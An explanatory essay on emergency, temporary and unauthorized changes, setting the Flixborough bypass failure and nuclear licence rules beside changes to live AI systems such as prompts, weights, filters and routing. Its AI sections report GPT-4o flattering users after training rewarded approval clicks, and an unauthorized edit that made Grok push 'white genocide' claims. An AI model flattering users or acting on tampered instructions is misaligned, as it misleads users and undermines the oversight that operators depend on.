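# Emergency, temporary and unauthorized changes to hazardous plants and deployed AI systems

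## Kinds of change and what can be changed in a live AI system

Emergency changes to a running plant or computer system are made in a hurry, temporary changes are meant to last only a while, and unauthorized changes are made without permission. On 1 June 1974, an inadequately supported temporary bypass pipe ruptured at the Flixborough chemical works in England and released a cloud of flammable cyclohexane, which exploded, according to the official finding in Hansard (1975), the UK Parliament's record. On 14 May 2025, someone edited the instructions of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, without authorization, and Grok began answering innocuous questions with talk of "white genocide" in South Africa, Gizmodo reported.

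Chemical companies now handle such alterations through management of change, a written procedure for proposing, assessing, approving and recording changes to a plant or system before they take effect. The chemical engineer Richard Mundy points out in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that the idea was not common in 1974. *Introduction to Management of Change*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes the usual sequence. One person files a request. Qualified people, normally independent of that person, look for hazards the change might add, then authorize, amend or reject it. Often somebody outside the review team gives final approval. The company then informs or trains the affected workers and updates its documents.

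Like-for-like replacements do not need change review. The fertilizer company Mosaic's *Appendix A* (2024) exempts a new part only if it meets the existing design specification and has the same fit, form or function. A part made of a different material does not qualify. This exemption does not cover software. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on meeting expectations of EI Process safety management framework element 12* (2015) lists software and control systems, along with equipment, materials and staff, as things whose changes need review.

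### Temporary, emergency and unauthorized changes

A temporary change is meant to be removed or replaced by a stated date. Mosaic allows six months and can extend that if the reviewers and approvers agree. Once the extension runs out, staff must restore the original condition or file for a permanent change.

An emergency change goes through a shortened procedure because waiting for the normal one would cause harm. Organizations differ on what counts as harm. The US Internal Revenue Service's *Change Management Policy* (2026) reserves the emergency route in its computer systems for incidents in the top two priority classes and for threats of significant disruption. Mosaic's list includes injury, equipment damage, environmental impact and "severe economic impact". The last item is broad, because a stopped plant loses money every hour and a manager under pressure could use the phrase to justify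 many restarts.

An unauthorized change is one made without the approval that the organization's own rules require. If a company has never decided who may edit a chatbot's instructions, then no edit to them is unauthorized, however reckless. xAI did have a rule. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's statement that someone had circumvented its existing review process for such edits.

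These kinds overlap, because "temporary" describes how long a change lasts, "emergency" how fast people make it, and "unauthorized" whether they had permission. A single change can be temporary, urgent and approved. In April 2025 OpenAI found that an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, had made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. The company urgently edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a language model before it reads the user's message, to curb the flattery while it brought the older model back. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the edit a temporary fix. An emergency change can also be permanent, as when an engineer closes a security hole overnight by the shortened procedure. If an engineer corrects a spelling mistake in a system prompt without the required sign-off, the change is unauthorized even though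 it hurts no one, and the next person could use the same gap to make a worse edit.

The bypass at Flixborough was an authorized change. The General Works Manager and the plant managers decided on it at a meeting on 28 March 1974, the morning after a reactor began to leak, according to the Court of Inquiry's *The Flixborough Disaster*. But the bypass did not get a competent review. The works engineer had left, and nobody on site had the mechanical qualifications and the authority to deal with a novel engineering problem. No one calculated whether the bent pipe and its flexible joints would withstand the forces on them. The HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, now asks in *Plant modification / Change procedures* that authorization come after a technical investigation and from people who are both competent and senior. The managers at Flixborough were senior but lacked the engineering competence,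 so a rule requiring only a manager's approval would have allowed the bypass.

The bypass was also not an emergency change in the sense above. The operators had already shut the plant down to cool, and waiting a few more days would have reduced production.

### The parts of a live AI system

A live system is a plant in operation or an AI system that people are using now. To its users a chatbot looks like one thing, but the company behind it can alter at least six parts of it separately:

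- the **model weights**, the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds to text;
- the **system prompt**;
- the **safety filters**, separate programs that screen users' messages or the model's replies and block some of them;
- the **routing**, which decides which of several models answers a given request;
- the **software that generates text**, which runs the model on its chips, picks each next piece of text and keeps track of the conversation;
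- the **tool permissions**, which settle what the model may do outside the conversation, such as running commands or sending email.

The times below are rough. Companies tend to publish such figures only after something has gone wrong.

| Part | How quickly it can change | Who can usually change it | How they undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Weeks or months to train a new version; about a day to switch versions | The developer's training and release teams | Put the previous weights back into service |
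| System prompt | Minutes to hours | The operator's engineers, sometimes the user | Restore the earlier text |
| Safety filters | Minutes for a setting, longer for a retrained filter | The operator's safety and engineering staff | Restore the earlier setting or filter |
| Routing | Minutes to hours | The operator's product and infrastructure engineers | Restore the earlier rule, if the earlier model can still run |
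| Text-generating software | Hours to days | Infrastructure and product engineers | Reinstall the earlier version or repair the fault |
| Tool permissions | At once | The operator, a customer's administrator or the user | Withdraw the permission; actions already taken stand |

Weights are slow to change because a new version needs new training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company first trains a base model on examples of good responses. It then has the model write responses, scores them with reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. GPT-4o went through five major updates of this kind in about a year. Engineers have no dependable way to find one bad trait in the finished weights and delete it. The April 2025 update combined several changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down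 clicks. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have led the model to flatter users. The company therefore had to withdraw the whole version, including any improvements.

A system prompt is text, so a new one can take effect almost as soon as an engineer saves it, but finding out whether it works well takes longer. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company spent several weeks testing a line that told Claude Code, its programming agent, to keep its replies short, and added it to the live prompt on 16 April 2026. Broader tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. Users can sometimes change a system prompt too. OpenAI has published a command that lets users of Codex, its own programming agent, remove one instruction from the prompt stored on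 their computers.

There is little public evidence about safety filters. *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (The AI Downside, 2026) describes user reports that an update in late August 2026 made Google's Gemini app refuse harmless creative writing and even a question about document formatting. The site is anonymous and devoted to AI's failings, so its account deserves some caution. Even if the reports are accurate, they don't show which part Google changed, because a stricter filter, a new line in the system prompt or a retrained model can each produce the same refusal.

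Routing changes are better documented because users complained about them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, an automatic router chose between a quick model and a slower one that reasons at length. Users objected to the results, and OpenAI said that it had fixed buggy routing and brought GPT-4o back for Pro users, Fortune (2025) reported. In a note dated 11 December 2025, quoted by Gizmodo, the company announced the end of automatic switching for people on its free and cheapest plans and presented this as a matter of choice. The router had also been sending messages that showed signs of psychological distress to models designed to handle them, and The Decoder pointed out that this stopped too. OpenAI justified the change by saying that the new default model scored better on safety benchmarks. That may be a fair trade-off, but a review that treated the change purely as a product decision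 would have missed its effect on safety.

Changes to the software that generates a model's text can make its answers worse even when its weights stay the same. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three such faults at Anthropic in August and early September 2025. A routing error affected 16% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model in its worst hour. A wrong setting on one type of server corrupted output for several days. A fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, affected a smaller model for almost two weeks. Anthropic runs Claude on three makes of chip, so engineers have to check any infrastructure change on all of them.

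In March 2026 the company made two more changes of this kind, both to save time. On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code does before it answers. Users could raise the setting, but most left it alone, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March it released code that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from a session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the code clear it again at every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several layers of testing. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

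Limits on an AI system's use of tools can be written into its prompt or enforced by separate software. According to Slashdot, the prompt for Codex instructs the model never to run certain destructive commands unless the user has clearly asked for them. One of these commands discards work that a programmer has not yet saved to the project's history. The instruction only makes the model less likely to run such a command, whereas separate software can block it whatever the model writes. Either kind of limit can be changed in a moment, but changing it back does not recover lost work. Tools are therefore the part of the system where reversing a change does the least to reverse its effects.

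### Hotfixes, workarounds, rollbacks and staged rollouts

A hotfix is an urgent repair applied to live software outside the normal release schedule. OpenAI made one when it edited GPT-4o's system prompt late on the Sunday night after the update.

A workaround avoids a fault's effects without removing the fault. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example. While training its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI unknowingly rewarded metaphors about goblins and similar creatures, and the habit spread to conversations where nobody had chosen that personality. OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it traced the cause, so it added an instruction to Codex that suppresses these metaphors. The habit is still in the weights, and a user can restore it by removing the instruction. The Sunday-night edit to GPT-4o was a workaround as well as a hotfix, because the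 weights that produced the flattery stayed in service.

A rollback returns a live system to its previous version. OpenAI began rolling back GPT-4o on Monday 28 April 2025 and took about 24 hours to restore the older version everywhere, because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. A rollback works only if someone has kept the old version in working order. The IRS requires staff to have a validated way to roll back or recover for every change to its systems.

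In a staged rollout, a company releases a change to a small share of users or machines first and widens it if no harm appears. OpenAI tried the GPT-4o update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, before giving it to everyone on 24 and 25 April. The trial tracked approval clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Flattery can raise all of these, so the results supported the launch when they should have exposed the fault. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway.

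### Three views and five questions

Some people hold that a temporary change needs the same full review as a permanent one before it takes effect. Others hold that emergencies need a faster route, with the full assessment afterwards. A third group holds that safety comes from keeping changes small, releasing them in stages and reversing them at the first sign of harm. Supporters of these views disagree about whether people can undo a change to a live AI system in time, whether end dates keep temporary changes temporary, whether review after the change is good enough, whether access controls stop unauthorized changes, and whether outsiders can check what a company changed.

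## The case for treating a temporary change like a permanent one

The main argument for fully reviewing a temporary change is that a planned removal date is no reason to design it less carefully. A pipe under pressure carries the same load whether its owners mean to keep it for two months or twenty years. In April 1975 the Court of Inquiry into the Flixborough disaster recommended that any modification be "designed, constructed, tested and maintained to the same standards as the original plant". Nine months later Trevor Kletz, safety adviser to a division of the British chemical company ICI, went further in a newsletter for its staff. He wrote in *Must Plant Modifications Lead to Accidents?* that "the word 'temporary' is best avoided" and that "there are only modifications" (Kletz, 1976).

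### How Nypro built the bypass

Nypro, the company that ran the Flixborough works, made the raw material for a type of nylon. In one step, it blew air through cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, in a chain of six reactors at 155°C and 8.8 kg/cm² (1 kg/cm² is close to atmospheric pressure). Cyclohexane boils at about 80°C in the open, so if it escaped from a reactor, much of it would turn to vapour at once.

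On the evening of 27 March 1974, staff found cyclohexane leaking from reactor 5 and shut the plant down. The next morning they found a crack about six feet long in its steel shell. According to the Court of Inquiry, staff had earlier sprayed the reactor with cooling water as a makeshift way to dilute small leaks, and nitrates in the water had attacked the steel and caused the crack. Nobody at Nypro had known that this could happen.

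At that morning's meeting the managers decided to remove reactor 5, connect reactor 4 directly to reactor 6, and restart. The Court of Inquiry could not establish who had suggested the bypass. It found that everyone present considered it a routine plumbing job and that nobody noticed the two openings to be joined were at different heights. Only the area engineer, A. B. Blackman, was seriously worried about restarting before anyone knew why reactor 5 had cracked or whether the other five reactors were cracking too.

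Nypro had told its staff that they could take problems to J. F. Hughes while the works engineer's post was vacant. Hughes was an engineer at the National Coal Board, which owned part of the company. Turney (2024) points out in *Lessons for Managers and Engineers Today* that nobody contacted him during the work. Hughes told the inquiry that he would have insisted on inspecting the other reactors and finding the cause of the crack before any restart.

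The openings were 28 inches across, but the largest suitable pipe on the site was 20 inches. Engineers checked that a pipe of that size could carry the flow and that a straight length would hold the pressure. But the bypass had to step down from one opening to the other, so the workshop welded three lengths into a dog-leg, a pipe with two bends and parallel but offset ends. The only drawing of it was in chalk on the workshop floor. Fitters bolted each end to the existing bellows, corrugated metal sleeves that let hot pipework expand.

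Nobody looked at the bellows manufacturer's guide, which explained, with diagrams, that engineers must not put two bellows out of line in one pipe without adequate support. Robert Skelton, a chemical engineer at Cambridge, told Chemistry World that reducing the diameter from 28 inches to 20 also added stress. The welders and fitters did careful work, but the Court of Inquiry could find nothing good to say about the assembly beyond its accurate dimensions and sound welds.

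The pipe rested on four scaffold poles, which were meant to keep its weight off the bellows during assembly and were probably adequate for that. Nothing held the pipe down or stopped it from moving sideways. Blackman had sketched proper supports, bolted to the pipe and fixed firmly to the reactor's base, but nobody built them and he did not insist. The plant was running again by 4 am on 1 April, a little over four days after the leak.

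The bypass ran for two months. People often passed it, and one witness noticed that under pressure it seemed to lift slightly off its poles, but nobody inspected it closely. On 29 May staff shut the plant down to repair a leak elsewhere. They were warming it up again on Saturday 1 June when, shortly before 4.53 pm, the bypass tore away and left two 28-inch holes. Vapour escaped and exploded with the force of 15 to 45 tons of TNT. The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, and damaged more than 1,800 houses. It also destroyed the main office block, which would have been full on a weekday.

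The Court of Inquiry concluded that the wish to resume production had kept Nypro's managers from seeing the danger, and that nobody at the company had knowingly risked lives. It also thought that stripping and inspecting the other reactors would have kept the plant idle for several days, which would incidentally have given staff time to build the bypass without rushing, and that somebody would then probably have spotted at least some of its faults.

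### Why a dog-leg pipe turns under pressure

In an ordinary closed pipe, the liquid pushes outwards on both ends and the metal wall holds them together. Bellows are designed to stretch and shorten like a concertina, so they cannot resist a pull along their length. The full pressure of the liquid therefore pushes inwards on each end of a pipe between two bellows.

The size of that push, the thrust, is the pressure multiplied by the area on which it acts. A circle 28 inches across measures 71.1 cm, which gives

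area = π × (35.56 cm)² ≈ 3,970 cm²

thrust = 8.8 kg/cm² × 3,970 cm² ≈ 35,000 kg, or 35 tonnes.

The inquiry report gives 38 tonnes because it uses the "effective" area of the bellows. The corrugations bulge beyond the 28-inch bore, and the liquid presses on them too. Dividing 38 tonnes by 8.8 kg/cm² gives about 4,320 cm², the area of a circle roughly 29 inches across.

In a straight pipe, the two thrusts act along the same line and cancel, so the pipe is compressed but does not turn. At Flixborough, each reactor stood 14 inches lower than the one before so that the liquid ran downhill. Short level pipes joined the reactors, and the liquid dropped inside the reactors. With reactor 5 gone, the bypass had to make that reactor's 14-inch drop, so the thrust from reactor 4 acted along a line 14 inches higher than the thrust from reactor 6.

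Two equal pushes in opposite directions along different lines make a thing rotate. A driver does this to a steering wheel by pushing the top to the right and the bottom to the left. In the bypass, the upper end tended to rise and the lower end to drop, which fits what the witness saw. With so little support from the scaffold, the bellows had to resist most of this turn. If T is the thrust, h the difference in height and d the distance between the centres of the two bellows, the sideways force on each one is

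F = T × h / d.

The Court of Inquiry put this force at about 2.8 tonnes, which corresponds to bellows about 16 feet apart. That is much smaller than 38 tonnes, but engineers do not expect bellows to take any sideways force.

Under such a force a bellows becomes unstable, and at a certain pressure some of its corrugations suddenly deform permanently, which engineers call squirm. To test whether squirm had caused the disaster, government researchers built a copy of the bypass in the ruins of the plant and heated it. Both bellows squirmed at 160°C and 9.8 kg/cm² but stayed gas-tight until 14.6 kg/cm², so squirm alone could not explain the rupture.

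D. E. Newland, an engineering professor at Sheffield, suggested how squirming could make the pipe fold. When the lower bellows squirms, the pipe swings downwards and gathers speed. The bellows then stops the end of the pipe abruptly, but the rest keeps moving and bends at the lower welded joint, which begins to act as a hinge. As the pipe folds, the pressure drives its two ends towards each other, at about 40 miles an hour by Newland's estimate, and rips both bellows apart. Stiff bellows are more dangerous than soft ones because they hold until the pressure is higher, which makes the fold more violent. The researchers' copy had soft bellows, so it squirmed without folding.

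Newland calculated that, with the actual scaffold and at 150°C, the bypass was unlikely to fail completely at 9.3 kg/cm², had an even chance of doing so at 9.9 and was very likely to at 10.6. The Court of Inquiry thought it quite possible that the pressure on the last afternoon had reached 9.2 or a little more while the bypass was fully hot, a combination the bypass had never been exposed to before. Rupture was still improbable on these figures, but the inquiry accepted it as the explanation because every other explanation seemed less probable.

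### A leak test at 9 kg/cm²

Before the restart, Nypro's staff had filled the system with nitrogen at 9 kg/cm² and found no leaks. The test showed that the joints were tight, but it revealed almost nothing about the strength of the assembly, because 9 kg/cm² is barely above the working pressure of 8.8. The pipe was also cold during the test, and bellows squirm at a lower pressure when they are hot.

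The plant's safety valves opened at 11 kg/cm², so the operators could let the pressure rise from 9 to 11 without triggering any automatic device, and nobody had tested the bypass in that range. At least one technician regularly let the pressure reach 9.1 or 9.2 during start-up before releasing some gas. The Court of Inquiry saw nothing wrong with this, since the original plant was safe up to the valve setting. The bypass had lowered the plant's actual pressure limit, and the control room staff had no way of knowing.

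The British Standard for such pipework required a test with water at 1.3 times the "design pressure" or more. It was unclear whether this meant the working pressure, which gives a test pressure of 11.4 kg/cm², or the valve setting, which gives 14.3. The Court of Inquiry believed that a test to the standard would almost certainly have broken the bypass and averted the disaster. That may be slightly too confident for a test at exactly 11.4, which might have missed the fault, because cold bellows on a test rig at Nottingham squirmed at between 11.2 and 11.6. There is little doubt that a test at 14.3 would have broken the bypass.

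OpenAI's small trial of the flattering GPT-4o update had the same weakness, because it measured how much users liked the update. Full review of a temporary change has to include a test that the change could fail.

### Other explanations of the rupture

The official explanation depended on an unlikely event, so others proposed alternatives. John Cox, a consultant who advised Nypro, argued that a nearby 8-inch pipe had burst first. In his account, two loose bolts caused a leak that caught fire, the flame weakened the pipe until it split, and a small explosion then knocked down the bypass. The Court of Inquiry agreed that the bolts had probably been loose but rejected the rest as a long chain of improbable steps, which it compared to balancing ten billiard balls on top of one another.

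Cox presented his case again at a conference held 33 years after the explosion, as *Flixborough revisited*, from Britain's Society of Operations Engineers (SOE), reports. His evidence included a soot-covered fan rotor that had landed 50 metres away, in a direction that did not fit the main blast. At the same conference Jim Venart, a mechanical engineer from the University of New Brunswick, argued that the flow of liquid had made the bypass vibrate until one of the bellows tore. In *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, the British regulator, HSE, still accepts that a fire on the 8-inch pipe may have caused the rupture.

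The chemical engineer Ralph King argued in *Flixborough 25 years on* (Process Engineering, 2000) that water was to blame. Staff had removed a bent stirrer from reactor 4 some months earlier, so water could settle at the bottom. In his theory, the mixture erupted and the pressure jumped when the boundary between this water and the hot cyclohexane above it reached about 145°C. Turney reports that Tim Snee of the Health and Safety Laboratory later mixed the two liquids in closed vessels and measured a sudden rise of almost 4 bar (about 4 kg/cm²). In start-up conditions, that would have been enough to pass the safety-valve setting. The published study, *Interaction Between Water and Hot Cyclohexane in Closed Vessels*, was more cautious and called for larger experiments to settle the matter.

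King's theory has the clear advantage of explaining why the bypass failed on that day, after two months of service. But the case for full review does not depend on which theory is right. According to SOE, Cox and Venart both regarded the design of the bypass as the ultimate cause. King wrote that the jump in pressure would probably not have broken a well-designed plant. Even if the 8-inch pipe did split first, the Court of Inquiry had established that the split was far too small to produce the vapour cloud that exploded, so most of the cyclohexane must have come through the holes the bypass left when it failed.

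### What the inquiry recommended

The Court of Inquiry made five recommendations on the soundness of the plant, the first of which was the one about equal standards. The second, which would have changed most at Flixborough, was that after any significant modification to a pressure system holding hazardous material, a person the authorities recognized as competent should inspect and test it before it went back into use. The Court also wanted the existing rules on modified steam boilers to cover such systems, a clearer British Standard, and compulsory testing with water.

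At the time no such rules existed for plants like Nypro's. According to Hansard, Harold Walker, the minister who presented the report to Parliament, said he had been astonished to learn this. John Ellis, an MP with constituents among the dead, argued that a safe basic design is of no use if adaptations and repairs do not get the same strict scrutiny.

The Court of Inquiry recommended that when an important post is vacant, managers take special care over decisions its holder would normally have made or advised on. At Nypro that would have meant asking Hughes. The Court also wanted all engineers to learn the basics of other branches of engineering, because the senior staff, who were chemical engineers, had failed to recognize a simple mechanical problem.

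These recommendations set a standard for the finished work and call for an inspection at the end, but they do not settle who must review a proposal beforehand or what the reviewer should look for. Turney says in *Flixborough*, written forty years after the disaster, that they leave out part of what a company must consider when it changes a plant. He finds the missing part in the first issue of the *Loss Prevention Bulletin*, a safety periodical launched within months of the explosion, which proposed a formal system for checking even the smallest changes to equipment, materials and operating procedures. Turney judges that this system, together with the inquiry's design rules, would almost certainly have prevented the disaster. He is less sure that it would have addressed the vacancy behind the disaster, which arose when the works engineer resigned, because a change that a company does not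 choose may never trigger its change procedure.

### Kletz's rules

ICI had already begun to work out the details in February 1975, when groups of its managers and engineers started meeting almost every week to discuss accidents that modifications had caused. Kletz published the rules they arrived at. Before anyone changed a plant or process, a competent manager and a competent engineer had to approve the change in writing, "however cheap, temporary or permanent" it was. They had to check, among other things, that it would not upset the relief valves, alarms or trips (devices that shut equipment down automatically), that the materials were right, and that no equipment would face conditions beyond its design. Afterwards they had to go and look at the finished work, because "what does not look right is usually not right".

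The rule covered cheap changes because some of them had killed people. On one tank, somebody had blanked off a 6-inch vent and used a 3-inch opening instead, a job so small that it needed only a clearance certificate. The smaller vent later choked while workers were blowing air through the inlet pipe at 75 psi. The tank could withstand only 5 psi, and its end blew off, killing two men. In another accident, a start-up team had put a temporary filter in a compressor's suction pipe, between the compressor and its low-pressure trip. When the filter choked, the trip could not detect the low pressure. The compressor drew in air, and the fire that followed did more than £100,000 of damage.

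Kletz did not trust signatures alone. He wrote that long checklists tend to grow until people stop using them, while short ones leave things out. His answer was a two-part safety assessment form that two or three people complete together. In the upper part, they underline everything the proposal alters in a long list that includes temperature, start-up, maintenance and the loads on pipework, supports and bellows. The lower part has 18 questions, such as whether the change could over-pressurize some part of the system or whether an engineering code applies to it. For each question, they write down any problem and what to do about it. An assessor signs the form, and the plant manager and engineer check it.

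With hindsight, the bypass fails this form, which lists the word "bellows" and includes a question about codes that points to the British Standard. This is unsurprising, because the form's designers knew about Flixborough. Kletz also acknowledged that the results would be no better than the knowledge of the people who filled it in. The men who built the bypass, as he put it, "did not know what they did not know", and people in that position can answer "no" to 18 questions in good faith.

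In a near miss at ICI, engineers had to remove a blocked heat exchanger and replace it with a straight 20-inch pipe. The exchanger had stood on the floor and held up the pipes on either side. The new pipe had no support, so its weight hung from those pipes and pushed the bellows in them sideways. The plant engineer had not consulted a piping specialist because the pipe had no bends and looked simple. A few days before start-up, a senior engineer who happened to walk round the plant questioned the arrangement, and ICI added a support.

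ICI's piping code dealt with this better than the form could. It required drawing-office staff to check any modification to a pipe that carried hazardous material and was 3 inches or more across. An engineer could follow that rule by knowing what the pipe carried and measuring it, without sensing that the job was difficult. Nobody at Nypro sensed any difficulty, but a rule of this kind would have stopped the bypass before it reached the workshop, provided that the company had somebody qualified to do the checking.

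The message about temporary changes became standard teaching. Thirty years after the explosion, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, sent factory workers a one-page bulletin. The bulletin, *Flixborough* (2004), tells them to evaluate every change, "even Temporary ones".

### A bypass that took nine days

Kletz described a temporary pipe that was handled properly. One Sunday morning in 1972, staff at an ICI plant saw vapour coming from a large cyclone, a vessel that separated catalyst dust from flammable gas at about 400°C. They shut the plant down at once and found a hole three-eighths of an inch long. They examined the whole vessel, inside and out, and the pipework around it, and found that the vessel was badly worn but the pipework was sound. At a meeting on Wednesday, staff decided to remove the vessel for repair and run the plant with a temporary bypass.

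The engineering department finished designing the pipe and its supports at 10 pm that day. The pipe was 36 inches across and 15 feet long, with two bends. The workshops had built and installed everything by the following Sunday morning, and the plant was in full production by Tuesday. From the first sign of vapour to full production took nine days, compared with a little over four days at Flixborough.

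Paperwork accounted for very little of the difference. The design took less than a day, and most of the nine days went on finding out what was wrong with the vessel and making the pipe and supports. Nypro had skipped the investigation of the vessel and half of the fabrication.

The comparison somewhat favours ICI. Its gas was at only 10 psi, so the same calculation gives a thrust on the pipe of four to five tonnes, about an eighth of the load at Flixborough. ICI also had a drawing office with people who knew how to design pipes, while Nypro had no qualified mechanical engineer on the site. And Kletz, who called the job "impeccably" handled, was writing about his own company. Still, the case shows that a large chemical plant could design a temporary pipe properly without standing idle for months.

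### The objection that full review is too slow

Nine days is a long time if a company has many changes to make. Mundy (2024), in *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster*, supports thorough review but warns that an inefficient process can delay changes that would make a plant safer and tempt people to bypass it. Bypassing is the worse danger for anyone who wants strict rules, because a change that staff hide from the procedure gets no review.

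Kletz understood why people would be tempted to skip the procedure. Start-up teams work under great pressure, and well-meaning supervisors want to help production. Some supervisors had been free to approve simple changes themselves and might resent losing that power. He wanted companies to involve supervisors in designing modifications, to print a reminder on every work permit to check whether the job was a modification, and to give start-up teams a "modifications man" from outside who did not share their deadline. He relied most on persuasion, because he thought people would follow the procedure only if they had discussed real accidents and believed in it.

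Kletz argued that the procedure reduces its own workload. It takes considerable time and effort, so a company must either hire more staff or make fewer changes, and he preferred fewer changes. He accepted that many modifications raised output or efficiency or gave customers a purer product, but not all of them were essential for these purposes. Before starting on the form, his reviewers had to ask whether the change was necessary, whether it was worth the money and what else they could do instead. In ICI's experience, he wrote, the result was "fewer modifications as well as better ones".

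This is a good answer to the complaint about workload, although Kletz gives no figures for how many changes ICI dropped or how many accidents it avoided. He does give some evidence that informal care is not enough. On one new plant, the start-up team knew that changes could have side effects and tried to look for them as they went along. A year later, a formal review found twelve places where the relief valves no longer matched the plant. Formal review can also fail. A design team once added steam to the vent stack of a refrigerated tank, after an approval process that usually brings careful technical scrutiny. The condensed steam froze and blocked the stack, which caused the tank to rupture.

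A compulsory review also makes it somebody's job to object, which is easier than volunteering an objection. The newsletter does not mention this benefit. SOE reports that many years after Flixborough, some chemical engineers told Kletz they would probably have noticed something wrong there but might have kept quiet for fear of interfering in others' work. Blackman was worried and had a sketch of proper supports, but neither delayed the restart.

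Kletz does not answer the part of Mundy's warning about changes that would make a plant safer. "Modifications are rarely so urgent that we cannot STOP and THINK," he wrote. That was true of the Flixborough bypass and of ICI's own, because both plants had already shut down and waiting cost only money. It is less convincing when the system is still running, the fault is already hurting people and the change would fix it. The newsletter offers almost nothing for that case beyond a provision that if a start-up team must change something at night, somebody checks it the next morning.

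## The case for a faster route in emergencies

Kletz's rules offered little guidance for when a running system has a fault that is already hurting people. Supporters of a faster route argue that waiting for a full review before changing such a system prolongs the harm. They want organizations to set up a shorter procedure in advance, with a named person who can authorize the change, a minimum check before it takes effect, an end date and a full review soon after the change.

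### A reactor licence that prohibited a safety measure

During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators needed to shut off the accumulators, tanks that use compressed nitrogen to push cooling water into the reactor. If the tanks stayed open, nitrogen could enter the core. But the reactor was still under substantial pressure, and the plant's technical specifications, the detailed operating rules attached to its licence, prohibited shutting off the tanks in that state. Nobody had foreseen this situation during licensing.

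The NRC (1982), the US nuclear regulator, gave this example when it proposed to let plants depart from their licences in an emergency. Until then its rules had allowed no departures, and companies were reluctant to act against a licence. The NRC described other ways that following a licence strictly could do harm. Several pieces of equipment might fail together and leave the crew with conflicting emergency procedures. A routine test might come due in the middle of an accident and distract the crew or tie up equipment they needed.

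The NRC published the final rule in April 1983 as paragraphs (x) and (y) of 10 CFR 50.54. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, has a parallel rule for plants licensed under a newer part of the code. That rule, *Facility licensee requirements*, lets a company take "reasonable action" against its licence only in an emergency, when public health and safety need the action immediately and no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is "immediately apparent". The NRC also ruled out using the exception when there is time to amend the licence in the normal way.

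There was disagreement over who should approve a departure. A group that reviewed the lessons of Three Mile Island wanted the most senior people available from both the company and the NRC to agree first. The NRC rejected requiring its own staff's agreement because this would amount to amending the licence by the wrong procedure and would shift responsibility for safety away from the company. The NRC employees on site might also be unqualified to judge. One commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, wanted a senior reactor operator to decide, because he understood that ordinary operators had no training in the reasons behind the technical specifications. The final rule requires approval from at least a licensed senior operator.

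Under the NRC's draft clarification, *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), the decision passes to more senior company staff if they are available, and they need neither an operator's licence nor the senior operator's agreement. An industry template had required both the emergency director and a senior operator to approve. The NRC accepted that companies could follow the template but declined to require it. The template seems better, because a senior manager without an operator's training could repeat the Flixborough managers' mistake.

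The eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* requires a company that departs from its technical specifications to tell the NRC as soon as practical, and within an hour at the latest. While the event continues, the company must also report the results of further assessments, how well its protective measures are working, and anything about the plant's behaviour that it does not understand.

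In its 1982 proposal, the NRC promised to examine each use carefully and to penalize a company only if its action was unreasonable in the circumstances. Without such a promise, operators who expected to be punished for an honest misjudgement would hesitate in an emergency. The NRC also admitted that it had given companies little guidance on which situations qualified and had given its own staff no standard for deciding when to penalize them. It asked the public for suggestions on both.

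### What chemical plants must do first

The main US rule on changes to hazardous chemical plants has no such exception. OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, requires employers to have written procedures for every change except a like-for-like replacement. Under paragraph (l) of its process safety standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, those procedures must cover five matters before any change:

- the technical reasons for it;
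- its effect on safety and health;
- any alterations to operating procedures;
- the length of time for which it is needed;
- the authorization it requires.

The employer must also inform and train the affected workers before the changed part of the plant starts up. If the change is big enough to alter the plant's recorded safety information, somebody must check before start-up that the finished work matches its design.

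These requirements apply at any hour, but OSHA does not fix how many people must take part or how long they must spend, so a company could write a procedure that takes half an hour to cover all five matters. In Appendix C to the standard, which is nonbinding, OSHA suggests that a checklist reviewed by one authorized person may be enough for a minor, well-understood change. For a complex or significant change, it suggests a hazard study and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. The amount of review depends on the difficulty of the change, not its urgency, so an engineer could get a simple urgent repair approved quickly, but rearranging the relief valves would still call for the hazard study and departmental approvals, even at midnight.

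Appendix C also covers temporary changes, which OSHA says have caused a number of catastrophes. It advises employers to set and monitor a time limit for each one, because temporary changes otherwise tend to become permanent. When the time is up, the employer should use the same change procedure to make sure equipment and working methods return to their original state. OSHA leaves the length of the limit to the employer.

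Mosaic's *Process Management of Change (MOC)* (2024) is one company's attempt to fill these gaps. It gives a temporary change the same review as a permanent one, as Kletz wanted, and adds a step in which a coordinator decides whether the change will stay. Normally, a request goes from the coordinator to the manager who owns that area of the plant, then to specialists in each relevant discipline, and then back to managers for approval. An emergency change skips the specialists. The coordinator reviews the request, the area owner and a second manager approve it, and staff carry it out. The usual tasks before start-up still apply.

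If staff do not then reverse the change, the coordinator should file a new request within three business days and link it to the first. The new request goes through the process from the beginning and is sent to the specialists.

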